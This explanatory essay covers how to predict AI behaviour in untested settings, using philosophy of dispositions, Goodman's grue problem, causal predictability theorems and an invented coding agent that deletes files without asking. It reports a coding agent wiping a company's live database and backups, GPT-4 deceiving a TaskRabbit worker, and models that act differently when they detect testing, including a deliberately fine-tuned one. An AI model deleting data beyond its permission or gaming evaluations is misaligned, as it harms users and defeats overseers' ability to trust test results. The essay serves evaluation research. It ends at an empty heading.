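# Evidence standards for predicting how AI systems will behave in untested settings

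## Predictions about settings no one has tested

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually tests it on many tasks and publishes a summary of how it behaved, often in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators and government bodies do similar work. Most people who read the results want to know how the system will behave later, in settings the tests did not cover. Answering that question requires extrapolation, which is an inference from a source setting, where someone gathered the evidence, to a different target setting.

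Testers often have to extrapolate because they can't test the target setting directly, sometimes because doing so would be too dangerous. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can ethically ask a system to design a viable virus or plan an attack on critical infrastructure as a test. The paper suggests testing on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating from those, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it apart, though it concedes that finding the shared structure is the hard part.

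Other behaviour is too rare for ordinary testing to catch. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) states that OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised destructive actions at a rate of 0.019% in internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for the earlier GPT-5.5. If 0.019% is a rate per task, it amounts to about one task in 5,300. A tester who ran 3,000 independent tasks would be more likely than not to see no such action. At the same rate, a million tasks in real use would produce about 190.

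Some settings are also too new to have been tested, because every customer who installs a system creates a new one. In April 2026 a coding agent (an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer by itself) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who blamed AI firms for building agents into public-facing infrastructure without checking that the integrations would work safely.

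### An invented coding agent

In a hypothetical case simpler than the PocketOS one, testers give a coding agent 3,000 tasks on test machines. In 90 of them, the agent takes a destructive action, such as deleting or overwriting files, without asking the user first.

| Test tasks | Number | Destructive action without asking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 2,700 | 54 | 2% |
| Without a backup | 300 | 36 | 12% |
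| All | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |

The agent has never destroyed live data, meaning data that people are currently relying on. Its owner now wants to use it on live servers, where 60% of tasks have no backup, and needs to predict what it will do there.

The mix of tasks will change, since only 10% of the test tasks lacked a backup. Researchers call this a distribution shift. The live servers also introduce something that no test task contained, so reweighting the test results cannot account for it.

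### Fragile glasses

The owner's question is about a disposition, which is a stable property of a system defined by what the system would do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The standard example in philosophy is a fragile glass, which may sit on a shelf for a century without cracking and still be fragile the whole time. Unlike its colour or shape, its fragility cannot be seen by looking at it.

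Few philosophers defend, without qualification, the simple definition that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. The definition needs the word "would" because, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) explain in *Dispositions and Powers*, a plain "if" would make an iron pot that nobody ever strikes count as fragile, since no blow has ever failed to break it. Even with "would", the philosopher David Lewis (1997) called the definition "Simple indeed – but false" in *Finkish Dispositions*, citing a counterexample from C. B. Martin. In it, a device next to a dead wire senses any approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact. The wire is dead even though it would carry current if a conductor touched it.

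Another counterexample is more useful for thinking about AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces it to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. A glass packed in bubble wrap doesn't break when struck, although it is as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility, as an antidote masks a poison's toxicity. The fragility is masked even if the wrapped glass is never struck, so we can't identify the mask from the glass's history alone. *On Dispositional Masks* calls this difficulty the actuality problem.

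Something can also seem to have a disposition it lacks. Lewis imagined a styrofoam plate that makes a distinctive noise when struck. Someone nearby hates styrofoam and tears the plate up on hearing the noise. The plate would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile. Similarly, a buggy test script that wipes a folder whenever an agent opens it would make a harmless agent look destructive.

Some philosophers would rather keep the simple definition and redescribe the glass. Choi and Gundersen hold that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Friend and Kimpton-Nye object that repairs of this sort never end: a vase would also survive a blow in a vat of honey, or a very slow blow, and people understand the word "fragile" without having such a list in mind. This dispute matters less for prediction than it seems, because both sides expect the wrapped glass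 to survive and the bare one to break, and differ only over how to describe the wrapped one. A forecaster needs a statement of the conditions, and Friend and Kimpton-Nye allow that an open-ended list might do for purposes other than defining a word.

### A disposition as a function

Voudouris and colleagues turn the idea into something one could measure. On their account a disposition is a function,

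p(v | π, θ)

which reads: the probability of the behaviour v, given the context π and the system θ. More exactly, π stands for the features of the situation that help to cause the behaviour, and θ for the properties of the system that do so. Hold the system fixed, let the context vary, and the way the probability moves is the disposition. For a glass, v is breaking, π includes the force of the blow, and θ is whatever it is about the material that makes it give way. Fragility then comes in degrees, and one can compare two glasses even if nobody has ever struck both with the same force. The account requires that something in the system cause the behaviour, jointly with the context. It does not require anyone to know what that something is.

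For the coding agent, v is a destructive action without asking, and π includes whether a backup exists and whether the data are live. The tests give estimates of about 2% with a backup and about 12% without one, both on test machines, but the owner wants the values for live servers. The headline figure of 3% is an average of the two estimates, weighted by the nine-to-one mix that the testers happened to choose, so a different mix would have given a different figure for the same agent.

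The problem of endless exceptions remains, because the forecaster must still decide what to put into π. If π omits a feature that matters, such as the wording of the request or a sign that someone is watching, that feature can mask the behaviour or trigger it without the forecaster knowing why. For fragility, most of the relevant features are known from physics. Voudouris and colleagues say that AI has no comparable theory yet, and that nobody knows which features of a cybersecurity task make it hard for a language model or which cues most strongly elicit deception. They see the field's central work as finding this out through experiments that vary the context.

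### Capability and propensity

The same formula covers two kinds of disposition, capabilities and propensities. A capability is a disposition to succeed at a task, and it varies with how demanding the task is, such as how many digits a sum has. A propensity is a disposition to choose one kind of action over another, and it varies with the incentives and cues in the situation, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether anything suggests oversight. A system can have the capability to do something but almost no propensity to do it, or the reverse.

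Deleting a database takes one command, so the coding agent is clearly capable of it. The owner is asking mainly about its propensity to do so. But failures of capability and propensity can be hard to tell apart from outcomes alone. According to the OECD summary, the PocketOS agent deleted the database after misinterpreting a routine task, which sounds more like a failure of comprehension than a readiness to take risks. If so, a clearer task description might have prevented the deletion, but it would have done little to stop an agent that understood the task and went ahead anyway.

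The mathematics differs as well. More capability never hurts. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is now a single number for the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it only rises from there. A propensity, by contrast, can be too strong as well as too weak, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue. They offer a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. The middle option is the best of them, and an over-cautious system will miss it just as a reckless one will. So they give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit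 b₂, and multiply two S-curves:

σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

With some rescaling, the result is a curve that peaks midway between the limits and falls on both sides. A coding agent that asks permission before every keystroke is also far from the peak.

Evidence from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggests that distinguishing propensities from capabilities improves prediction slightly. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, first from the capabilities that the question demands, and then from those plus the propensities that it calls for. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the classifier had not seen, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On new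 questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from chance. The larger gain is still small, but it appeared when the classifier had to extrapolate, as any prediction about an untested setting must. However, answering exam questions is very different from running commands on a server.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, also lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. It lists affordances too, such as the tools a model has access to and the degree of human oversight. The code classes unreliable performance as a propensity, whereas Voudouris and colleagues would more naturally see it as a shortfall in capability.

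### Which system the claim is about

Voudouris and colleagues compare an AI product to a glass in a padded box, where a claim about fragility must specify whether it covers the glass alone or the glass in its box. At the centre of the product is the model, the trained network itself. Around it, a developer puts a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each combination is a different system with a different θ, so finding that the bare model can produce harmful text does not contradict finding that the filtered product never shows it.

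OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card* distinguishes safety training, which changes the model, from product measures such as a sandbox, which isolates a coding agent's commands from everything else on the computer. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's card for a later model, covers the avoidance of "data-destructive actions" under model training.

Readers of user reports can easily confuse a model's propensities with the effects of the safeguards around it. Vaughan found that every reported case of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting files had happened with full access and no sandbox, and recommends the sandbox for that reason. The advice is sensible, but the finding shows very little about the model, because a deletion inside a sandbox does little damage and few users would bother to report it. We would expect the same reports from a model that was equally prone to deleting files with or without a sandbox.

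The *Code of Practice for GPAI* addresses the problem by defining "model" to include versions with different tools and safeguards. A risk assessment must cover the most advanced versions, even if they have few or no safeguards. When a developer compares two models, however, the word refers to a single version of each.

In the invented case, the 3,000 results come from one combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. If the owner also gives the agent administrator rights on the live servers, or removes a confirmation step, the system has changed along with the context, and the results apply to a version that is no longer in use.

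### Evidence and standards of evidence

Several kinds of evidence could help predict what the agent will do. A record of behaviour, such as the count of 90 destructive actions, summarises what the system did where people observed it. Researchers can also run controlled tests that change one condition at a time, for instance by setting the same task with and without a backup. They can check whether other systems, or earlier versions of this one, show the same pattern. They can identify the parts inside the system that produce the behaviour and work out how those parts interact. Finally, they can commit to a forecast before the agent goes live and check it against real use.

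An evidence standard is a rule for what kind and amount of evidence a claim needs before anyone may assert it or act on it. Two engineers can agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about connecting the agent to the live servers, because one is satisfied with 3,000 test tasks and the other wants a trial on a full copy of those servers. More evidence may resolve their disagreement, but only if they agree on what would be enough.

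The Code of Practice contains a standard of this sort. It requires developers who sign it to run evaluations with "external validity", so that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". According to the Code's glossary, one way to show this is to document the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it diverges from the real world. The owner of the coding agent could quickly and accurately document that nine in ten test tasks had a backup, that only four in ten live tasks will have one, and that no test touched live data. But the glossary gives no figure for how much divergence is too much.

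## What a record of behaviour cannot settle

The 3,000 test results for the invented coding agent fit more than one prediction about live servers, because no test involved live data. The agent took destructive action in 2% of tests with a backup and 12% of tests without one. If those rates hold on live servers, the mix of tasks there would give an overall rate of 8%. But the agent might be three times as likely to take such actions when the data are live, which would make the rate 24%, or half as likely, which would make it 4%.

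This is a case of underdetermination, in which several hypotheses fit all the evidence but predict different things elsewhere. More testing of the same kind, such as another 30,000 tasks on test machines, would make the 2% and 12% figures more precise but leave the three forecasts just as far apart.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist who has examined many emeralds and found them all green. Goodman then defines a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

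Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is therefore both green and grue, so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t must be blue to be grue, so the two hypotheses predict different colours for it. If all emeralds are grue, those emeralds have been blue all along and do not change colour at t.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and could object to "green" for the same reason. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning shows which is safe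 for making predictions.

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have based many more past predictions on it. When two hypotheses have equally good records, his rule is to choose the one with the better entrenched words. This is a fair description of what people do, but it gives little help to someone forecasting an AI system, because people have used "cautious" for centuries to predict each other's behaviour and only for a few years to predict the behaviour of software.

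Grue-like hypotheses are also less far-fetched for AI systems than for emeralds. Nobody knows of a process that would make a stone's colour depend on when someone first looks at it, but an AI system's behaviour can easily depend on whether someone is testing it, because tests often look different from real use. A system that detects the difference, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, can respond to it.

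*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example in which a simulated agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. A robust agent avoids lava whatever else is on the grid. A cue-dependent agent steers by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A conditional agent tries to save steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. All three get through the tests safely, but only the robust agent is safe to use. Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would expose the other two, but a tester would think to do this only if they suspected that the guardrails affected the agent's behaviour.

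Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled a test and behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a system, but not how often they do so when nobody intends it.

The paper's central theorem is that no behavioural test can tell apart two hypotheses that agree on every tested situation and differ only elsewhere. That follows almost at once from its assumptions, and it is as true of emeralds as of language models. A more informative result limits how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in use can differ. Let R record which of the two settings the system is in, each with probability one half, and let S stand for everything the system can observe. Then

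gap ≤ √(2 · I(S; R))

Here the gap is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or group of actions. I(S; R) is the mutual information, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If they reveal nothing, behaviour cannot differ. But the bound loosens quickly as they reveal more. It guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only if the observations carry less than 1% of the information needed to identify the setting with certainty. A live server full of customer records presumably reveals far more than that.

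Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers hidden triggers that are rare in testing but common in use. If a fraction ε of test cases contain the trigger and the tester draws m cases at random, the chance of missing it is (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava proves that the worst-case error of any estimate of the risk in use has a lower bound proportional to that chance. If one test case in 3,000 contains the trigger and the tester draws 3,000 cases, the chance of missing it is 37%. If the coding agent's trigger is live data, which no test case contains, then ε is zero and running more tests does not reduce the bound.

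### Predicting an agent from its choices

An observer who assumes more about a system can predict more. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system acts as if it had a model of the world and chose the best option according to that model. They then calculate which choices an observer could predict in a new setting.

A structural causal model can represent the system's picture of the world. It has a list of variables, a function that computes each variable from other variables and hidden factors, and a probability distribution over the hidden factors. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through other variables. To predict the effect of setting the variable Z to the value z, written do(z), one replaces Z's function with the constant z and leaves every other function unchanged. The result can differ from what is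 observed in cases where Z happened to equal z, since those cases may be unusual in other ways.

The real environment has a structural causal model too, and it may differ from the system's. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is *grounded* in its training environment, meaning that the possible outcomes of every decision have the same probabilities in its model as in the real environment. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. They also assume that the system takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and that the observer can see the utility, Y, which ranges from 0 to 1. The observer must also have seen what follows each decision, so a record of a system that only ever did one thing would not be enough.

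A system is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better in every internal model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability would be enough for many safety purposes if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, also takes one of two values. There are five equally common types of patient, which differ in ways nobody can observe. Someone proposes using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for all of them.

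The table shows the outcomes in two models that the AI might have, here called A and B. T0 and T1 are the treatments.

| Patient type | Z in training | Training, T0 | Training, T1 | A with drug, T0 | A with drug, T1 | B with drug, T0 | B with drug, T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
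| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models give the same results in training, so the training record cannot show which one the AI has. With the drug, Model A gives treatment 0 an expected value of 0.2 and treatment 1 an expected value of 0.8, while Model B gives them 0.8 and 0.4. An AI with Model A will therefore choose treatment 1, and an AI with Model B will choose treatment 0.

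The models agree about types 1 and 4, who had Z = 1 in training, but disagree about the other 60% of patients, who had Z = 0. A forecaster who looked up the training patients with Z = 1 would find that treatment 1 had worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, and would probably predict treatment 1. That prediction would be wrong if the AI has Model B.

The AI's preference gap is the expected value of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0. It is 0.6 in Model A and −0.4 in Model B, but other models fit the record too. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap in every model that fits. For the remaining 60% of patients, treatment 1 might always work and treatment 0 never, which adds 0.6, or the reverse, which subtracts 0.6. So the gap can lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Because it could have either sign, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The record still narrows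 the range, which would be −1 to 1 without it.

### When the record rules out an action

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. To rule out a decision d′, the observer needs an alternative d whose lowest possible value is above the highest possible value of d′. Let c be the context, meaning whatever the system observes before it decides. The lowest possible value of d is

L(d) = E(Y | c, z; d) · P(c, z; d) / (P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d))

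and the highest possible value of d′ is

H(d′) = (E(Y | c, z; d′) · P(c, z; d′) + 1 − P(z; d′)) / (P(c, z; d′) + 1 − P(z; d′))

where E is an average, P is a probability, and the letter after each semicolon is the decision taken. A grounded system is weakly predictable under do(z) if and only if L(d) − H(d′) > 0 for some pair of decisions. The term 1 − P(z; d) is the share of training cases in which Z had some other value, so that nobody knows what z would have done to them. L assumes that all of those cases would turn up in context c and turn out badly, and H that they would all turn out well.

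The medical example has no further context, so both denominators equal 1. The lowest value for treatment 1 is 0.4, and the highest for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is −0.4, as found above.

If Z had been 1 for 80% of the training patients, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would be worth at least 0.8 and treatment 0 at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0 for patients on the drug. Because there are only two treatments, the AI would also be strongly predictable for these patients.

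In cases like this one, the observer can rule out the worse treatment when q(1 + g) > 1, where q is the share of training cases that had the relevant value of Z under either treatment, and g is the difference in success rates among those cases. In the medical example g is 0.5, so q must exceed two thirds. Even if g were 1, the largest possible difference, q would have to exceed one half. For the coding agent's owner q is zero, so no value of g meets the condition.

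Because the theorem is an "if and only if" result, a better analysis of the same data would not help when the inequality fails. In that case, one can construct two internal models that fit the whole record but favour different decisions. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from several environments tighten the bounds.

### If the assumptions fail

Real systems will meet these assumptions only roughly. If the medical AI's beliefs about its training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, Bellot and colleagues estimate that the range for its preference gap widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. An imperfect optimiser might reliably prefer one option to another only when their values differ by more than a threshold λ. The difference in the theorem must then exceed λ instead of zero. In the version with 80% of patients, the guaranteed difference was 0.2, so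 with a threshold of 0.25 the theorem could no longer predict the AI's choice.

A mistake about the AI's goal is more serious. The AI might have learned to pursue its own measure of the patient's progress, which only correlates with the marker Y that the doctors care about. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can learn nothing from the record about the AI's choices in other settings.

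Suppose the observer knows that when the marker indicates health, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower bound on the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, and the lower bound on the opposite preference is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. A bound of this form cannot rise above zero however much data the observer collects, so it cannot exclude a treatment. To exclude one, the observer would also need to know how often the AI counts an unhealthy reading as a success.

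Theorem 3 shows that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how, the gap can again lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Some information about the change makes the record useful again. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training, and both the AI and the observer know these figures. For patients with Z = 1, the gap then cannot fall below −0.55.

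The theorem guarantees very little here, because the owner of the coding agent has only a rough idea of what the agent is optimising and of how the live servers will differ from the test machines. It is also a worst-case result, which treats every internal model that fits the record as possible, however contrived. Someone who found Model B implausible could reasonably bet on treatment 1. But their reasons for doubting Model B would have to come from outside the record, perhaps from experiments under other conditions or from evidence about the system's internal workings.

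### Behaviour without a theory

In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) argues against one possible response to a record's need for outside help, which is to give behaviour no weight until a theory explains how to interpret it. The paper finds this rule in well-known criticisms of AI by Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus, among others.

The rule has a sensible motive, because people readily see minds where there are none, as they did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 that imitated a therapist. The evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the testers had prompted the model heavily during the test. Go programs that had beaten the best human players turned out to be vulnerable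 to a simple encirclement strategy.

Under the rule, passing a test is no evidence that a system has a general ability, such as understanding language, unless some theoretical feature makes the test relevant. For Bender and Koller that feature is symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for (this is unrelated to grounding in Bellot and colleagues' sense). Let H mean that the system has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the feature. Rushing expresses the rule as four conditions:

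- Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). Passing makes no difference on its own.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A). Passing counts in favour of the ability if the feature is present.
- Pr(H | not E, not A) < Pr(H | not A). Failing counts against the ability if the feature is absent.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E). The feature strengthens the case of a system that passes.

Rushing proves that together they imply Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E), which means that a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. By this logic, a dustbin, which can't answer our questions, is more likely to have symbol grounding than a student who answers them.

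Suppose, for example, that among systems with the feature, 80% of those that pass and 50% of those that fail have the ability. Among systems without the feature, the figures are 30% and 10%. The rule requires the ability to be equally common among all systems that pass and all systems that fail. If the rate is 40% in both groups, then 20% of the systems that pass and 75% of those that fail must have the feature.

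Insisting that the ability is impossible without the feature doesn't help the critic. Passing would still have to make the ability more likely among systems that have the feature while leaving its overall probability unchanged, so the feature would still have to be rarer among systems that pass. The critic can avoid this conclusion by being certain from the start that language models lack the feature, but then no test result could change the critic's mind.

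A milder rule would treat behaviour as very weak evidence, and Rushing argues that it runs into a dilemma. If passing raises the probability of the ability by a tiny amount ε, then

Pr(H | E) = Pr(H | not E) + ε / Pr(not E)

If the last term is tiny, passing and failing are nearly equivalent, and in most cases the same absurd result follows. Otherwise, Pr(not E) must be close to zero, which means expecting almost everything to pass.

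This argument is less convincing because "most cases" leaves out a reasonable sceptic. Such a sceptic might give the feature a probability of 1%, think the ability impossible without it, and expect a third of systems to pass. If a pass raises the 1% to 2%, a failure lowers it to 0.5%. Among systems with the feature, the sceptic might expect 80% of those that pass to have the ability, and 20% of those that fail. The sceptic's probability for the ability would then rise from 0.6% to 1.6% after a pass and fall to 0.1% after a failure. A pass rightly counts in favour of the feature, but it adds only one percentage point because the sceptic started with a low probability. Several surprising passes in a row could add up to strong evidence.

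Rushing's own proposal would leave room for this sceptic's view. He proposes that evaluators assign a probability to each causal theory of how a system might produce the behaviour, then use the results to update both these probabilities and the probability that the system has the ability. If a language model starts lying, evaluators should lower the probability of theories under which this was unlikely.

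The proposal doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. If two hypotheses give every observed result the same probability, Bayes's theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged. A record that is strong evidence on many questions can therefore be no evidence on whether the coding agent behaves differently around live data. Rushing also excludes systems that hide their abilities from testers, although grue-like hypotheses are most worrying for those systems.

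### What the record does establish

The coding agent's 90 destructive actions prove that it sometimes takes such actions without asking. One would have been enough to prove this, without any theory of the agent's internals. A record with no such actions would not have proved that the agent always asks first. Successes at a task likewise prove that a system can succeed in the cases tested, but a system that had only memorised those answers would fail on any others.

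The record also rules out hypotheses that conflict with the test results. If destructive actions were equally common with and without a backup, we would expect about 9 in the 300 tasks without one, but there were 36. Chance almost never produces a difference that large. But the tasks without a backup may have differed in other ways, so the record doesn't prove that the missing backups caused the extra destructive actions.

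The record also supports bounds on how often a behaviour occurs under the test conditions, as Santos-Grueiro accepts. If the 300 tasks without a backup are a fair sample of such tasks, 36 destructive actions imply a long-run rate of roughly 9% to 16%, with 95% confidence.

A system's beliefs are harder to bound. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI's own model predicts the same outcome for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. Behaviour limits the difference between the two predictions only to a range of width 1 that always includes zero, so an observer can never show from behaviour that the AI expects its decisions to be unfair, or that it expects them to be nearly fair. Beliefs about harm can be bounded more tightly. In the medical example, a grounded AI must believe that treatment 1 leaves between 0% and 40% of the training patients worse off than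 treatment 0 would have.

An owner can also use bounds to plan a cautious launch. Suppose 95% of the coding agent's tasks stay on machines like those in the tests, with 60% of them lacking a backup, and the other 5% involve live data. If the tested rates hold for the 95%, the overall rate of destructive actions will be between 7.6%, if the agent never harms live data, and 12.6%, if it always does. The rate for the live tasks alone could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

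## Experiments that vary the conditions for one system

The coding agent took destructive actions in 36 of the 300 test tasks without a backup (12%) and in 2% of the tasks with one, but the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways. Perhaps most of the tasks without a backup were clean-up jobs, which involve a lot of deleting anyway. A tester could check by adding a backup to each of the 300 tasks and running them again. If the number of destructive actions fell from 36 to about 6, the missing backups would account for the whole difference. If it stayed near 36, the kind of task would account for it. A number near 20 would suggest that both mattered.

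These experiments test for covariation, meaning that a system's behaviour changes when some condition changes. Forecasters can use the results to decide which features of a new setting to examine, which they couldn't do from a single overall rate of the behaviour.

### Mill's methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the logic of these comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, an investigator collects cases in which something happened and looks for the only circumstance they share. If the 90 destructive runs had nothing in common except a nearly full disk, the investigator would suspect that the disk was the cause. Mill recognised that the method is fairly weak, because the same effect can have different causes on different occasions.

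Mill's method of difference compares two cases that match in every circumstance but one, where something happened in one case and not in the other. The circumstance that differs is the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause of what happened. For example, we know that a shot through the heart killed a man because he was alive and well just before it and nothing else had changed. Running the same task with and without a backup applies this method.

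The method of concomitant variations suits conditions that come in degrees. If two things vary in step, they are causally connected, but either may cause the other, or a third thing may affect both. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used this method by giving models seven system prompts, graded from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, and doing the same for three other propensities. In most cases the correlation between the prompted level and the measured level was at least 0.9, but for one model's introversion it was 0.12. Mill warned that a pattern fitted to a limited range of values may not hold outside that range.

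These methods suit AI systems unusually well because a tester can return a model to the same starting state and change one word. But a model's behavior is partly random, so a single pair of runs proves little, and testers have to compare rates over many runs.

### Invariance

Some correlations don't help predict how changing one variable will affect the other. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes causal relationships from other correlations by asking what happens under an intervention. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change to X that can affect Y only through X and is unrelated to Y's other causes. If Y changes under some such intervention, X is a cause of Y.

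A relation is invariant, in Woodward's sense, to the extent that it continues to hold under interventions. For example, the pull of a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. This relation holds for many lengths, including lengths nobody has tried, but it fails once the stretching damages the spring. The relation supports predictions within the range where it holds, and only experiments can show how wide that range is. Similarly, the rule that the coding agent deletes more often without a backup might hold in every programming language and under every system prompt but fail when the data are live.

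### Four steps to a measurement

Voudouris and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for measuring a disposition:

1. Specify the system, including any prompts, filters and tools around the model.
2. Hypothesise which features of the context cause the behaviour.
3. Define a scale for each feature, and place the test tasks on it before running the system.
4. Vary the features systematically and estimate the probability of the behaviour at each setting.

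They illustrate the procedure with arithmetic. A tester might suppose that a model's success depends on how many steps a problem has, how many digits its numbers have, and how much carrying it requires. The tester can determine all three from the problem itself, without running the model. The tester then writes problems that cover the range of each feature and gives them to the model repeatedly. The results show how the success rate varies with the three features, instead of giving a single score. The rate might fall gradually as the numbers get longer, but drop sharply beyond a certain number of steps. If a summary is needed, the tester could report the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds.

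Their other example concerns honesty under pressure, although the behaviour they propose to count, giving disallowed advice, is closer to compliance. The features are how strongly the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests monitoring. The third step is much harder for propensities than for arithmetic, because there is no agreed unit for moral justification as there is for the length of a sum, which can be measured in digits.

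Most AI testing skips the middle steps. For example, a model might score 62.5% on the MATH benchmark, which contains 12,500 competition problems. Voudouris and colleagues compare this kind of scoring to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. In their example, someone dips eight things into the tea, including glass tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score depends on which things happened to be available and doesn't help predict how a ninth would respond.

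### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, a more sophisticated approach, is the source of the S-shaped curve that relates success to a system's ability θ and a question's difficulty b. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the curve the same steepness for every question:

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A system whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system two units below succeeds 12% of the time. Analysts usually estimate ability and difficulty together from a grid showing which systems passed which questions.

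Voudouris and colleagues object that this makes the numbers circular, because a difficult question is defined as one that many systems failed, and an able system as one that passed such questions. Two questions can have the same difficulty b for unrelated reasons, and knowing b isn't enough to write a third question of equal difficulty. The estimates also depend on which other systems are in the grid, although a system's capability does not.

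The last objection matters little if the Rasch model fits exactly, because changing the set of systems then shifts only the zero point of the scale, not the gaps between systems. The gaps become unreliable when different questions are hard for different systems, which is likely if their training differed. Extrapolation is a more serious problem, because this method can't estimate a task's difficulty, b, until some system has attempted the task.

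The critique applies only to uses of the theory that lack an independent account of difficulty. Psychologists who study working memory can predict that a list will be harder to recall if the distracting items are the same words in a different order. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried something similar for AI by having GPT-4.1 rate the demands of each question against written rubrics. The ratings don't depend on which models passed, so they can cover new questions, but they rely on another language model's judgement.

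### Twelve factors in eleven settings

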